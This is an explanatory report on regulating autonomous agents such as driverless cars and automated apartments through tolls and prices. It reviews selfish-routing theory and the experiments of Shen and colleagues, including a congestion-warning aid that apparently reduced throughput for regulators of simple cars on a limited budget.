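# Does decision support help people who regulate autonomous agents? Evidence on collective welfare

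## What does it mean to regulate autonomous agents, and what can decision support do?

A regulator is a person who influences autonomous agents (machines or programs that make their own choices) by changing their surroundings through tolls, prices or rules, but has no power to override them. For example, a city official might set road tolls for self-driving cars that belong to thousands of people and companies, who chose the routing software to suit themselves. The official cannot take over a car or rewrite its program, but can raise the toll on one road, lower it on another, and watch where the traffic goes.

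Decision support is any automated aid to someone who regulates autonomous agents, from a map of current traffic to a program that changes the tolls by itself unless the official objects. An aid might improve the official's decisions, and it might also improve collective welfare, meaning the outcome for the whole system, such as the total traffic that gets through. Better decisions don't guarantee better welfare, because an official can read the traffic perfectly and still fail to improve it.

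*Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies* (Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues, 2017) describes the general case. It defines a "robot ecology" as a collection of machines that share a resource or an activity, belong to different owners, and make decisions that the regulator cannot interrupt without the owners' permission. Driverless cars are the main example. The paper also mentions buildings whose appliances compete for water and electricity, and the trading algorithms that increasingly drive financial markets.

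### What selfish routing costs

The cars need regulating because each one delays the others and its owner does not bear that delay. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard illustration in 1920, which Roughgarden (2007) works through in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes an hour if everybody uses it and half an hour if half of them do.

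For any single driver the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is quicker whenever somebody else stays off it. So everybody takes the narrow road, and everybody spends 1 hour. The average travel time, for any share x on the narrow road, is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 3/4 + (x − 1/2)²

The average travel time is 1 hour when everyone takes the narrow road (x = 1). It is lowest at x = 1/2, when half of the drivers arrive in 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes.

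The price of anarchy is the ratio between the average cost when everyone chooses selfishly and the lowest possible average cost. Here it is 1 divided by 0.75, or 4/3.

Selfishness hurts only some of the drivers in Pigou's example, but it hurts all of them in Roughgarden's other example, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968. Two routes each consist of a narrow stretch and a wide stretch, the traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. The city then builds an instant link between the midpoints, so that a car can drive both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. A narrow stretch never takes longer than a wide one, so every car uses both narrow stretches. They fill up, and every trip now takes 2 hours. All the drivers would prefer the old pattern, but none of them can restore it by changing only their own route. The example is also a warning to regulators, because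 the new road looks like an obvious improvement.

How much a regulator can gain depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic. If they rise linearly, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3, however large the network. If they rise with the fourth power of traffic, a common assumption in transport research, it can reach about 2.15. No single limit applies to all steeper curves.

Pigou proposed charging drivers for the delay they cause others. The toll on a road equals its traffic multiplied by the rate at which one more unit of traffic lengthens the trip. At the best split in the two-road example, the toll on the narrow road is 1/2 × 1, worth half an hour of a driver's time. A driver there spends 30 minutes on the road and pays a toll worth another 30, which together equal the hour the wide road takes, so no driver gains by switching.

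The size of the toll matters. A toll worth t hours leaves a share 1 − t of the drivers on the narrow road. A toll worth 15 minutes is too low and one worth 45 minutes is too high, and both give an average trip of just under 49 minutes. A toll worth a full hour empties the narrow road and raises the average to 60 minutes, the same as with no toll.

At the ideal toll, half of the drivers pay the equivalent of half an hour. That averages 15 minutes per driver, which equals the average time the toll saves. Counting time and money together, drivers are therefore no better off, and the whole gain goes to the city as revenue. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) cites a general result that Pigou-style tolls do not reduce drivers' combined time and toll where travel times rise linearly with traffic. Anyone claiming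 that tolls raised collective welfare therefore has to state whether they count the toll as a loss or as money the city can spend. Drivers also differ in how they weigh money against time. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out that Pigou's formula then no longer gives the right tolls, although suitable tolls still exist when all the traffic shares one origin and one destination.

### Regulators, supervisors and mechanism designers

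A dispatcher at a company that owns a fleet of robot taxis also watches over autonomous cars but, unlike a toll-setter, can stop a car or send it to another street. The dispatcher is a supervisor, meaning a person who can direct or override the agents, usually because one organisation owns them all. This report uses "overseer" for regulators, supervisors and anyone else who watches over agents. Much of what engineers know about people and groups of robots concerns supervisors and applies only partly to toll-setters. Both have to keep track of many machines at once, but a supervisor can correct a misjudgement with a direct order and usually knows what software the machines run. Shen and colleagues note that the owners in a robot ecology write their own algorithms, which the regulator probably does not know and which may differ between machines.

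Recent classifications of AI agents leave out the regulator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. A "collaborator" can take control of the agent's work at any point. At the highest level of autonomy, an "observer" can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The toll official has less control than an observer, because the city has no off switch for other people's cars.

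A mechanism designer works earlier, on the rules themselves. The designer looks for a scheme, often an auction or a set of payments, under which each agent does best by truthfully revealing what it wants. For example, a city might auction rush-hour slots on a bridge so that no car gains by misstating what the trip is worth to its owner. The designer can then calculate the best allocation from the truthful reports. Shen and colleagues give several reasons why a regulator often cannot count on this. Truthful schemes do not always exist, especially when agents come and go and conditions change. Some that exist in theory require too much computation or private information. The designer also needs to know beforehand what the agents can do and what situations they may face, which a regulator may have no quick way to find out. They conclude that the regulator "must experiment in real time".

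### Why regulators learn by trial

Calculating the half-hour toll in Pigou's example requires knowing exactly how traffic affects travel times on both roads. Without that knowledge, the official has to try a toll, let the traffic settle and look at the result. *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) proves that an authority with a particular traffic pattern in mind can find, in a manageable number of trials, tolls that produce it, without ever learning how traffic affects travel times.

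Watching the cars is not enough to determine which traffic pattern to aim for. *Computing Optimal Tolls in Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions* (Barman, Bhaskar and Swamy, 2015) showed that two networks can respond identically to every possible toll and yet need different tolls. For example, suppose one city has Pigou's roads. In a second city, one road always takes 1 hour and the other takes 1 + y hours when a share y of the traffic uses it. Without tolls, all the traffic in each city takes a single road, and the average trip lasts an hour. In both cities, a toll worth half an hour on that road moves half the cars to the other road. The average trip falls to 45 minutes in the first city but rises to 75 minutes in the second. An official who only counted cars would see the same change in both cities and could not tell that the toll had shortened trips in one and lengthened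 them in the other.

The problem becomes solvable if each trial also reveals the total travel time. Barman and colleagues proved that the authority can then find the best tolls after a number of trials that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, reached a similar result for a municipal authority that does not know at first how congestion builds on its roads. Both proofs assume idealised traffic, in which every trial runs until no driver wants to change route. A human official facing a growing jam may not wait that long, and an official who measures traffic too early draws the wrong conclusion from the trial.

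### How much an aid decides

Decision aids differ most in how much they decide for the regulator. The table orders six kinds of aid on that basis, using the example of an official worried about a bridge.

| Kind of support | What the official gets | What the official must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the state | A live map with the number of cars on each road | What will happen next, whether it matters, what to do |
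| Forecasting | The expected number of cars on each road a few minutes from now | Which of the figures matter, what to do |
| Warning | The bridge turns red because traffic will soon exceed its capacity | Why the cars are heading there, which toll to change |
| Listing options | Three toll changes that could relieve the bridge | Which one to choose, if any |
| Recommending | Advice to raise the bridge toll by 20 cents, or a full plan for every road | Whether to accept |
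| Acting unless vetoed | Notice that the toll will rise in one minute | Whether to object, within the minute |

The largest jump is from warning to listing options. Maps, forecasts and warnings describe traffic, but an option is a proposed change to tolls, and to propose one sensibly the software needs some estimate of how the cars will respond. Even an accurate forecast lacks this estimate if it assumes today's tolls, so an official who has only the forecast must supply it.

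Explaining the agents' behaviour is another kind of aid, but it does not fit the order. An explanation, for example that most cars stop using the bridge once the toll passes 60 cents, leaves every decision to the official but provides knowledge that the official would otherwise have to gain by trial and error.

At the bottom of the table, the worry is instead that the person stops paying attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises this worry about users who mainly approve an agent's consequential actions, and lists as an open question how to keep their approvals from becoming meaningless. A veto that nobody uses is an even weaker check, because the agent goes ahead unless someone objects.

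### Reliance, anchoring and mental models

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. Suppose the program has no data on tonight's football match and recommends a lower toll on the stadium road. The official lowers it, and the road jams. The risk exists even at low levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify agents, places it at Level 1, below the level at which the AI acts as a consultant.

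Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Suppose the program does have data on the match and recommends a higher toll, but the official remembers last week's false alarm and leaves the toll unchanged.

Both terms describe what a person does, which can differ from what the person feels. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) uses the related terms over-trust and under-trust for a mismatch between a user's trust and the machine's real abilities. An official may distrust a program but follow it anyway because the shift is busy and accepting its output is easy.

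Anchoring is the tendency to judge closer to a value or verdict one has seen first, so advice can affect a decision even when it isn't followed. For example, an official who would have chosen 40 cents unaided might settle on 60 after seeing 70 on the screen.

A mental model is the regulator's understanding of how the agents will respond to an intervention. An official who knows that most cars are bound for the stadium district can foresee that raising the toll on a congested bridge will send them to the tunnel, which would surprise an official who saw only the congestion. In their driverless-car experiments, Shen and colleagues tested for this knowledge by asking participants afterwards which destination the cars preferred.

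All four terms describe one person's judgement, and its effect on collective welfare has to be worked out separately. In Pigou's example, the average trip lengthens with the square of the error in the split of drivers between the roads. An official who ignores correct advice and sets a toll worth 24 minutes instead of 30 adds 36 seconds to the average trip. This is under-reliance, but few drivers would notice the delay. An official who follows bad advice and sets a toll worth an hour loses the full 15 minutes that the right toll would save. A study that counts how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice would record one mistake for each official.

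### Helps or harms, compared with what?

Suppose, again on Pigou's roads, that an official working alone sets a toll worth 15 minutes, but sets one worth only 6 when using a new forecasting screen. The average trip takes 60 minutes with no toll, just under 49 with the unaided official's toll, and just under 55 with the aided official's. A program that found the ideal toll would bring it to 45. Trips with the aided official's toll are shorter than with no toll, but about 6 minutes longer than when the official works alone.

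Drivers saved about 5 minutes when a regulator used the screen, compared with no regulation, but that figure includes whatever the regulator would have achieved without the screen. Trips took about 6 minutes longer with the screen than with an unaided regulator. This second comparison isolates the effect of decision support. It requires two groups of regulators who face the same agents with the same powers, one with the aid and one without. Shen and colleagues ran it for a congestion warning, after an earlier study that included roads with no regulation.

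When decision support is compared with an automated regulator, the question becomes whether a person should set the tolls at all. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) analyses a rule that keeps adjusting tolls towards Pigou's formula, and proves that traffic eventually reaches the best pattern. The proof assumes that tolls change more slowly than drivers change their routes, so a person setting the tolls would need the patience to adjust them that slowly. The rule also takes its goal as given. A city that cares about ambulance routes or which neighbourhood gets the noise would first have to write those concerns into the rule. An official with decision support who does worse than the rule on average travel time might still do better on what the city cares about.

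## How well do people regulate autonomous agents without help?

Shen and colleagues measured how well people regulate autonomous agents without help, which gives a baseline for judging whether an aid helps. They ran two experiments, one with tolls for driverless cars and one with water prices for automated apartments. Some agents were simple, meaning they did not learn from experience. People regulated these well when they had limited power to change tolls or prices, but did worse when their power was unlimited. Other agents were adaptive, meaning they changed their behaviour as they learned. Regulation made no significant difference to the adaptive cars, and it harmed the tenants of the adaptive apartments.

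### Tolls for 300 cars

In the first study, 48 students and research staff at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi each spent 25 minutes setting tolls for 300 simulated cars. The cars drove around a small network with four junctions, A to D, and the task was to get as many as possible through junction D. Participants had a live map showing where every car was, how many cars were on each road and how many each road could hold. They received no forecasts, warnings or advice.

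Jams in this simulation form abruptly. When N cars use a road with capacity C, their speed is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(0.25 × (N − C))) + 0.1

On a road with capacity 60, 50 cars travel at about 93% of full speed, but 70 cars travel at about 16%. The road carries only about a quarter as much traffic per minute with 70 cars as with 50. With 40 cars it would carry about 15% less than with 50, so overfilling a road reduces traffic flow far more than leaving it a little empty.

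Each car repeatedly picked the destination and route with the highest utility. For a car at junction i considering a trip to junction g, the formula was

u(i, g) = v(g) − t(i, g) − m(i, g)

Here v(g) is the value of arriving at g, t(i, g) is the car's estimate of the travel time's cost, and m(i, g) is the total toll on the way. Suppose arriving at C is worth 130 cents to a car, arriving at B is worth 110, and the travel time costs 20 cents either way. If the toll is 50 cents to C and 20 cents to B, the car nets 60 cents at C and 70 at B, so it goes to B. With equal tolls it would have gone to C.

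Participants did not know the values or the time costs, so they could learn how the cars responded to tolls only by trying different tolls. Each car drew new random values for the four junctions whenever it arrived at a destination. Junction C was worth 20 cents more than the others on average, but the values varied by more than that from trip to trip, so a participant had to watch many trips to notice the difference.

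The simple cars estimated travel times as if every road were empty. They would drive straight into a jam unless a toll kept them away. The adaptive cars remembered how long each road had taken and updated the figure after every trip:

new estimate = a × old estimate + (1 − a) × observed time

Each car had a random value of a between 0 and 1. If a car expected 10 seconds and needed 20, it would expect 12 seconds next time if a was 0.8, and 18 seconds if a was 0.2.

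Shen and colleagues combined each type of car with three levels of regulatory power. All tolls started at 50 cents, and participants with no power could not change them. Participants with unlimited power could set any toll between 0 and 99 cents, as often as they liked. With limited power, the size of each change was deducted from a budget that started at 30 cents and grew by 0.7 cents a second, for a total of $10.80 over the game. Raising one toll by 20 cents and lowering another by 10 used up the opening budget, which then took 43 seconds to recover.

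Twelve participants played each of the four versions that needed a regulator. For each type of car, the simulation also ran twelve times without a regulator. The participants had practised beforehand with cars that chose routes at random, so they had learned the controls but not how the cars in the actual game would respond.

### More power, less traffic

Shen and colleagues give the average scores only in charts, as a percentage of the best possible throughput, but their slides rank the six versions. The table combines that ranking with the answers to a questionnaire after the game that asked players which junction most cars preferred and whether the cars were learning.

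| Cars | Regulatory power | Rank by throughput | Named the favourite junction | Knew whether the cars learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 6th | no regulator | no regulator |
| Simple | Limited | 1st | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Simple | Unlimited | Joint 2nd | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Adaptive | None | Joint 4th | no regulator | no regulator |
| Adaptive | Limited | Joint 4th | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
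| Adaptive | Unlimited | Joint 2nd | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Simple cars with no regulator did significantly worse than every other version (p < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). Simple cars regulated by a person with limited power, meaning a modest toll budget, did significantly better than every other version (p ≤ 0.03 for each comparison). A person with no budget limit also improved on unregulated traffic, but by less.

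The level of regulatory power made no significant difference for the adaptive cars. These cars learned to avoid slow roads by themselves, which left less for a regulator to fix. In the slides, results were slightly better with unlimited power than with the other two levels, and with only twelve games per version, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

A city with simple cars therefore depends much more on its regulator than a city with adaptive cars. Shen and colleagues suggest that designers consider limiting the complexity of agents' algorithms, or at least make the algorithms easier for regulators to understand. But simple cars without a regulator produced the worst traffic. Also, the regulator does not choose the software in a system with many owners.

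### Water for eight apartments

The second study tested whether the pattern held in a different system. Forty students and research staff from the same institute, ten per version, set the price of water for eight simulated tenants over 30 simulated days of six periods each. The tenants wanted 300 units of water a day, but only 180 flowed into the shared tank. No water arrived in the first or last period, although the most valuable activities tended to fall at the beginning and end of the day. A good regulator would use prices to limit less valuable uses in the middle of the day, so that water remained for the evening and the next morning.

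Devices in each apartment scheduled the laundry, the dishes and other activities. An activity worth v to the tenant that used s units of water at price p gave a utility of v − s × p. For example, a wash worth 30 that uses 6 units of water gives a utility of 6 at a price of 4, and −6 at a price of 6.

Simple devices ran every activity with positive utility as long as there was water. Adaptive devices could shift a tenant's whole schedule by up to five periods. They chose the shift with the highest expected utility, based on the previous day's prices and the tank's average level on earlier days. A regulator with limited power could make up to three one-step price changes a day, while one with unlimited power could change prices freely.

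Shen and colleagues compared the tenants' total utility over the last five days, after participants had had 25 days to learn. With simple devices, limited power again led to higher total utility than either no power (p = 0.037) or unlimited power (p < 0.001). With adaptive devices, both limited and unlimited power lowered total utility compared with leaving prices alone (p < 0.001).

So the adaptive apartments did better without a human regulator, possibly because of how the devices estimated the water supply. By day 26 they were averaging over the previous 25 days, so the latest day counted for only one twenty-fifth of the estimate. Bad prices set in the first week still affected the schedules in the last, and a regulator who corrected them would have seen the full effect only slowly.

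The way the study calculates utility may also have contributed. The formula subtracts what tenants pay for water without crediting the money to anyone. A higher price therefore lowers the score of every activity that still goes ahead, and it raises total utility only if the saved water goes to something valuable enough to make up for that. The harm might look smaller if the building gave the money back to the tenants, but the paper reports no average prices, so the size of the difference is unknown. In the car study, by contrast, throughput doesn't include what drivers pay, or whether they reach the place they most wanted to go.

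Shen and colleagues conclude that simple agents and limited power gave the best results in both studies. The statistics fully support this for the cars. For the apartments, they do not list a significant difference between this combination and adaptive devices with fixed prices, so letting the devices learn and leaving the prices alone may have worked about as well.

### Did regulators adjust too much to learn?

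A regulator with unlimited power could have made the same toll changes as one with a budget, so the harm must have come from how people used the extra power. Shen and colleagues think they used it too often. Participants with unlimited power changed tolls substantially more than those with a budget, who were limited to an average of at most 0.72 cents per second. Many kept adjusting tolls without giving the cars time to respond. Participants who ran out of budget had to wait, which let them see the effect of their last change.

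On this account, participants formed a poor mental model of the cars because they adjusted too much. This is plausible, because if an official raises one toll and lowers another ten seconds later, the traffic responds to both and the official cannot tell which change had which effect.

The questionnaire supports this only in part. Of the 12 participants with unlimited power over simple cars, 7 named the favourite junction, where guessing would have produced about 3, although Shen and colleagues write that these participants were largely unable to identify it. With limited power, 9 of 12 named it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.67 on Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small samples).

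The answers about learning differ much more, with 8 of 12 correct under limited power and only 1 of 12 under unlimited power (p = 0.009 on the same test). Guessing would have given about 6 correct answers in each group. Most participants with unlimited power seem to have believed that the simple cars were learning. Constantly adjusting the tolls could cause this mistake, because cars that merely react to tolls then keep changing their behaviour.

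It is less clear that the poorer understanding caused the lower throughput, because frequent toll changes could also harm traffic directly. Every car received news of a new toll instantly, so a large change could send many cars onto a road that jams at 60, even if the participant knew which junction the cars preferred. The experiment varied how much participants could change tolls, and their knowledge varied with it. A further experiment could separate the two explanations by telling half of the participants with unlimited power that the cars prefer C and do not learn. If those participants still did worse than participants with a budget, ignorance could not fully explain the difference.

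The results for adaptive cars also give reason to doubt that better knowledge reliably meant better traffic. Participants with unlimited power over these cars did slightly worse on both questions than those with limited power, but their traffic flowed slightly better. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion. Shen and colleagues do not report whether the individual participants who named the right junction achieved higher throughput, and they report no comparable questionnaire for the water study.

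### The benefit of waiting

The benefit of leaving agents alone until they settle is called neglect benevolence. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, which concerns people who steer swarms of robots. The older idea of neglect tolerance is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance suffers. Neglect benevolence differs in that a period of inattention can improve the result.

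*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), by the same group, describes how this works. Twenty-one people each directed 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 hidden targets. When a person ordered a new direction, each robot misread it by a random angle, often a large one. The robots then averaged their directions with their neighbours' every two seconds until the group moved together. Each new order brought the errors back, so the robots had to start averaging again. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over targets without finding them.

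In one version of the task, messages took ten seconds to travel in each direction, so people had to wait 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. They gave an average of 17.8 orders, compared with 27.8 without the delay. The swarm stayed more closely connected, as the theory predicts when people wait, but they found only 16.7 targets instead of 19.9.

Some of that loss came from seeing the swarm's position ten seconds late. In a third version, Walker and colleagues kept the delay but added a display that predicted where the robots would be. People still gave few orders (18.9 on average) and the swarm stayed well connected. They found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the number found without the delay. So even with the display, people who gave fewer orders did not find more targets than people who gave orders frequently. The people in this experiment were also supervisors,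 who could tell the robots where to go. The experiment supports the idea that agents need time to settle, but it does not show that making a toll-setter wait will improve traffic.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) later proved, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, that waiting before giving an input is beneficial in a certain class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people timing a change in a swarm's shape could learn to come close to the best timing, and that a display showing the robots' progress towards agreement could help. The toll-setters in Abu Dhabi played only one game each, so some of them might have stopped over-adjusting with more practice.

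### Three principles about power and learning

From these two studies and a later one with a congestion warning, Shen and colleagues draw three general principles.

1. Adaptive agents typically require the regulator to spend more time learning how they behave.
2. Adaptive agents typically require the regulator to have more power in order to learn this.
3. More power tends to reduce the time the regulator spends learning.

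The argument for the first principle is that a regulator has more to learn about agents with a memory. Simple agents respond to the current state of the system, s, and the regulator's intervention, i. Adaptive agents also respond to h, the history of earlier interventions. Suppose an official distinguishes 10 traffic situations and considers 6 possible toll changes. With simple cars, the official has 60 combinations to learn about. If the cars also respond to the last two toll changes, each combination has 36 possible histories, for a total of 2,160 cases. Adaptive agents also take longer to settle, because each one adjusts to the new toll and then to the others' adjustments.

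The second principle holds because regulators learn by trying things. If they have more combinations to explore, they need to be able to make more changes.

The third is that more power leaves a regulator less time to watch the agents. The regulator has a fixed number of minutes to watch them, work out what to do and do it, and more power means more options to compare and more changes to make.

For adaptive agents, the second and third principles conflict. The regulator needs more power to learn how the agents behave, but more power also leaves less time to learn. Shen and colleagues do not estimate how strong each effect is, so a city cannot use the principles to decide how large a toll budget to allow. The car study tested only one budget between no power and unlimited power, and a budget twice as large might have worked better.

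On the questionnaire, participants with unlimited power did worse than those with limited power on both questions and with both types of car, which is the direction the third principle predicts. The results don't support the second principle. If regulators needed more power to understand adaptive cars, participants with unlimited power should have understood those cars better, but they did slightly worse. A defender of the principles could answer that these participants lost more by spending less time watching than they gained from extra experiments. That may be true, but with that kind of explanation the principles could fit almost any result.

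Shen and colleagues also came up with the principles to explain the results after seeing them. An earlier draft reproduced in their slides shows that they had expected more sophisticated agents to require more regulatory power, which is close to the second principle. They had also expected that more power would generally make agents easier to regulate, but with simple agents the opposite happened in both studies, so they probably didn't design the experiments to show that less power is better. The explanation still needs to be tested on new data, and they ask in the slides whether the results are "Just outliers?"

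### How far the results carry over

The participants were novices, and the only reward the car study mentions is a place on a high-score list. A professional who has managed the same roads for years would already know where most drivers are going and how long a toll takes to have an effect, and might use unlimited power well. The harm from unlimited power is best read as a finding about people who are still learning the system, although a professional would also have to relearn it after the owners updated their cars' software.

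The agents were also much simpler than real ones. In each game, the 300 cars were either all simple or all adaptive, and every car chose its route by the same basic method. A real city would have a mixture of designs. Shen and colleagues say the results could change with different algorithms, different information or regulators of different skill.

Finally, "no regulation" in the car study meant a toll of 50 cents on every road for the whole game. This was the starting toll, and nobody had chosen it to suit the traffic. Simple cars respond to a given set of tolls in much the same way throughout the game, so one well-chosen set, left alone after the first few minutes, might have kept the roads clear. Shen and colleagues did not include a comparison with well-chosen fixed tolls. It would show how much of the success of limited power came from people responding to traffic as it developed, and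 how much came from finding decent tolls and then lacking the means to spoil them.

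## What happened when regulators were given a warning system?

In their third experiment, Shen and colleagues repeated the toll game with a system that warned participants of congestion before it formed. Throughput stayed about the same in three of the four conditions but fell in the fourth, where people regulated simple cars on a limited toll budget. Without warnings, people in that condition had done better than people in any other.

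No other experiment appears to have directly tested whether decision support helps a regulator of autonomous agents. The evidence that the warnings did harm is suggestive, but it comes from 24 people who were not randomly assigned to have warnings or go without them.

The idea for the warning system came from the earlier results. In theory, unlimited power and adaptive cars should both be advantages, but regulators had not benefited from them. Shen and colleagues thought this was because regulators understood the cars too poorly, and that automated help might fix the problem.

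### How the warnings worked

The software tracked the percentage of cars that took each road at each junction. It used these percentages and the number of cars on each road to simulate the next 20 seconds of traffic. If the number of cars on a road exceeded its capacity at any point during the simulation, the road turned red on the participant's screen. If the number reached 75% of capacity but never exceeded 100%, the road turned yellow.

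Suppose a road with room for 40 cars has 25 on it, of which 10 will leave in the next 20 seconds. Another 30 cars are at the junction where this road begins, about to choose which road to take. If 60% of the cars at that junction usually take this road, 18 will join it. It will then hold 33 cars, or 83% of its capacity, so it turns yellow. If 90% usually take it, 27 will join, the road will hold 42, and it turns red.

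The simulation correctly predicted changes in traffic about 80% of the time. Shen and colleagues do not say how many of the mistakes were false alarms and how many were missed jams. The difference matters a lot to someone watching for red roads. Suppose a jam is coming on 10 of every 100 occasions, and the forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not one is coming. It would give 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones.

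Participants with a limited budget could also do little with 20 seconds' warning. The budget grew by 0.7 cents a second, so someone who had just spent all of it could change tolls by only 14 cents before the jam arrived. That would redirect only the cars whose two best options differed by less than 14 cents.

The yellow warning was hard to interpret. According to the simulation's speed formula, a road with capacity 60 carries the most traffic when about 50 cars are on it, and the yellow range for that road ran from 45 to 60. Yellow therefore included both a road working at its best and one with 60 cars, which carries about 30% less traffic. Roads with capacities of 40 and 75 were also yellow at their best loads. A participant who tried to clear every yellow road would have used toll changes on roads that needed none.

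Everything else followed the first car study. Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 48 participants, with an average age of 28, to simple or adaptive cars and limited or unlimited power, with 12 people in each combination. They used the participants from the first study as the comparison group without warnings, rather than running a new one.

### Less traffic in the best condition

With simple cars and limited power, throughput was significantly lower with warnings than without (t = −2.55, p = 0.019). Shen and colleagues write that the warnings had little impact in the other three conditions, but they show those results only in a chart and report no statistical tests for them.

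It is hard to tell how much the warnings reduced traffic, because the paper gives the difference as −1.31 (standard deviation 1.81) without stating the unit. If the unit is percentage points of the best possible throughput, the loss was small in practice.

With 12 people in each group, t = −2.55 implies that participants with warnings did worse on average than those without, by about 1.04 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with warnings would beat a randomly chosen participant without them about 23% of the time. This is a large effect by the usual conventions, but the estimate is very imprecise because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.9 standard deviations.

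Shen and colleagues describe the finding with varying confidence. They write in the body of the paper that the warning system "appears to have decreased throughput" in this condition, and in their slides that decision support "made Simple-Limited worse!" In the abstract, they list decision support among the things that can "diminish the social welfare" of robot ecologies, but do not mention that throughput hardly changed in three of the four conditions.

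### What participants learned

After the game, participants again said which junction most cars preferred and whether the cars were learning. The table shows how many of the 12 people in each group answered correctly.

| Cars | Regulatory power | Favourite junction, no warnings | Favourite junction, warnings | Whether cars learned, no warnings | Whether cars learned, warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
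| Simple | Limited | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Adaptive | Limited | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Simple | Unlimited | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Adaptive | Unlimited | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| All conditions (of 48) | | 27 | 20 | 22 | 26 |

In the condition where throughput fell, only 3 of the 12 participants with warnings named the favourite junction, compared with 9 of the 12 without. Three is no more than guessing would produce. The difference between the groups has p = 0.04 by Fisher's exact test, uncorrected for the eight such comparisons in the table.

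Shen and colleagues think some participants relied on the colours to see where congestion was coming and did not learn where the cars tended to go. The system did not explain how to relieve a red road, and these participants did not understand the cars' behaviour well enough to work it out themselves.

A red road leaves the regulator with a difficult choice. If too many cars are driving from B to C, the regulator could raise the toll on that road, lower the toll from B to D, raise the toll from A to B, or lower the toll from A to C. The best choice depends on where the cars are going. Cars passing through C on their way to D might take the direct road from B to D if it were cheaper. Cars headed for C have little reason to take that road, so lowering the toll from A to C might work better. Because budgets were limited, a participant who guessed wrong might have to wait before trying again.

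### Did the warnings stop people from learning?

The explanation fits the condition where the harm occurred. Most unaided participants in that condition had learned which junction the cars preferred, perhaps by watching the traffic while they waited for their budget to recover. If the colours drew aided participants' attention away from the cars, they could have prevented more learning in this condition than in the others.

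The rest of the table supports the explanation less. Across all four conditions, correct answers about the favourite junction fell from 27 without warnings to 20 with them, but 6 of those 7 losses were in the harmed condition. In the other three conditions combined, 18 of 36 people answered correctly without warnings and 17 of 36 with them, so the warnings did not generally stop people from learning which junction the cars favoured. Correct answers about whether the cars were learning rose slightly, from 22 to 26. Neither overall change is statistically significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.54, Fisher's exact test).

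The question about whether the cars were learning may not have measured much. Assuming everyone answered yes or no, 15 of the 24 unaided participants with simple cars believed the cars were learning, as did 13 of the 24 with adaptive cars, so as a group they could not tell the two kinds apart. Participants who received warnings did little better, with figures of 15 for simple cars and 17 for adaptive cars.

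Even in the harmed condition, poor knowledge may not have caused the poor traffic. The traffic could have caused the poor knowledge, because a car picks a new destination only after it reaches the last one. When the roads jam, cars make fewer choices, so participants see less evidence of the cars' preferences. The 12 people with warnings may also have happened to be weaker players, who would have learned less and moved less traffic even without the colours.

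The toll changes themselves could also have lowered throughput, if participants spent their budget on yellow roads despite knowing where the cars were going. Shen and colleagues reported how fast people changed tolls in the first study but not in the third. Comparing when and where people changed tolls would show whether those with warnings hesitated at red roads, as the explanation suggests, or reacted to too many of them.

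### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The main weakness is that the comparison is between two studies. Everyone in the third study had warnings and nobody in the first did, so the two groups may also have differed in ability, motivation or how the experimenters trained them. Random assignment within the third study does not rule out these differences, because it only determined which cars and how much power each person got.

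The participants in the third study did no worse in the other conditions, which is some evidence that they weren't weaker regulators in general. But regulation had made no significant difference to the adaptive cars, so weaker regulators might not have made much difference to them either. That leaves only one condition, simple cars with unlimited power, as a check.

Luck in the first study may have exaggerated the difference. The unaided group scored highest in that study, and top scores are usually partly due to luck, so a new group of 12 would probably have scored a little lower even without warnings (regression to the mean). Running a new unaided group at the same time as the group with warnings would have dealt with both this problem and the lack of random assignment.

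The experiment also had four conditions, which gave it four chances to produce a significant result by accident. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by four, which gives 0.0125, and the p-value of 0.019 is above that threshold. If the warnings had no effect in any condition, at least one of the four comparisons would still give a p-value of 0.019 or lower about 7% of the time. A correction is appropriate because Shen and colleagues ran their test to confirm a difference they had already seen in the chart.

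Even so, the data give little reason to think that warnings helped people who regulated simple cars with limited power, and the warnings may well have made things worse. The estimated harm is large, the questionnaire answers moved in the same direction, and the proposed explanation is reasonable. But this result alone is not enough reason for a city to reject a warning system.

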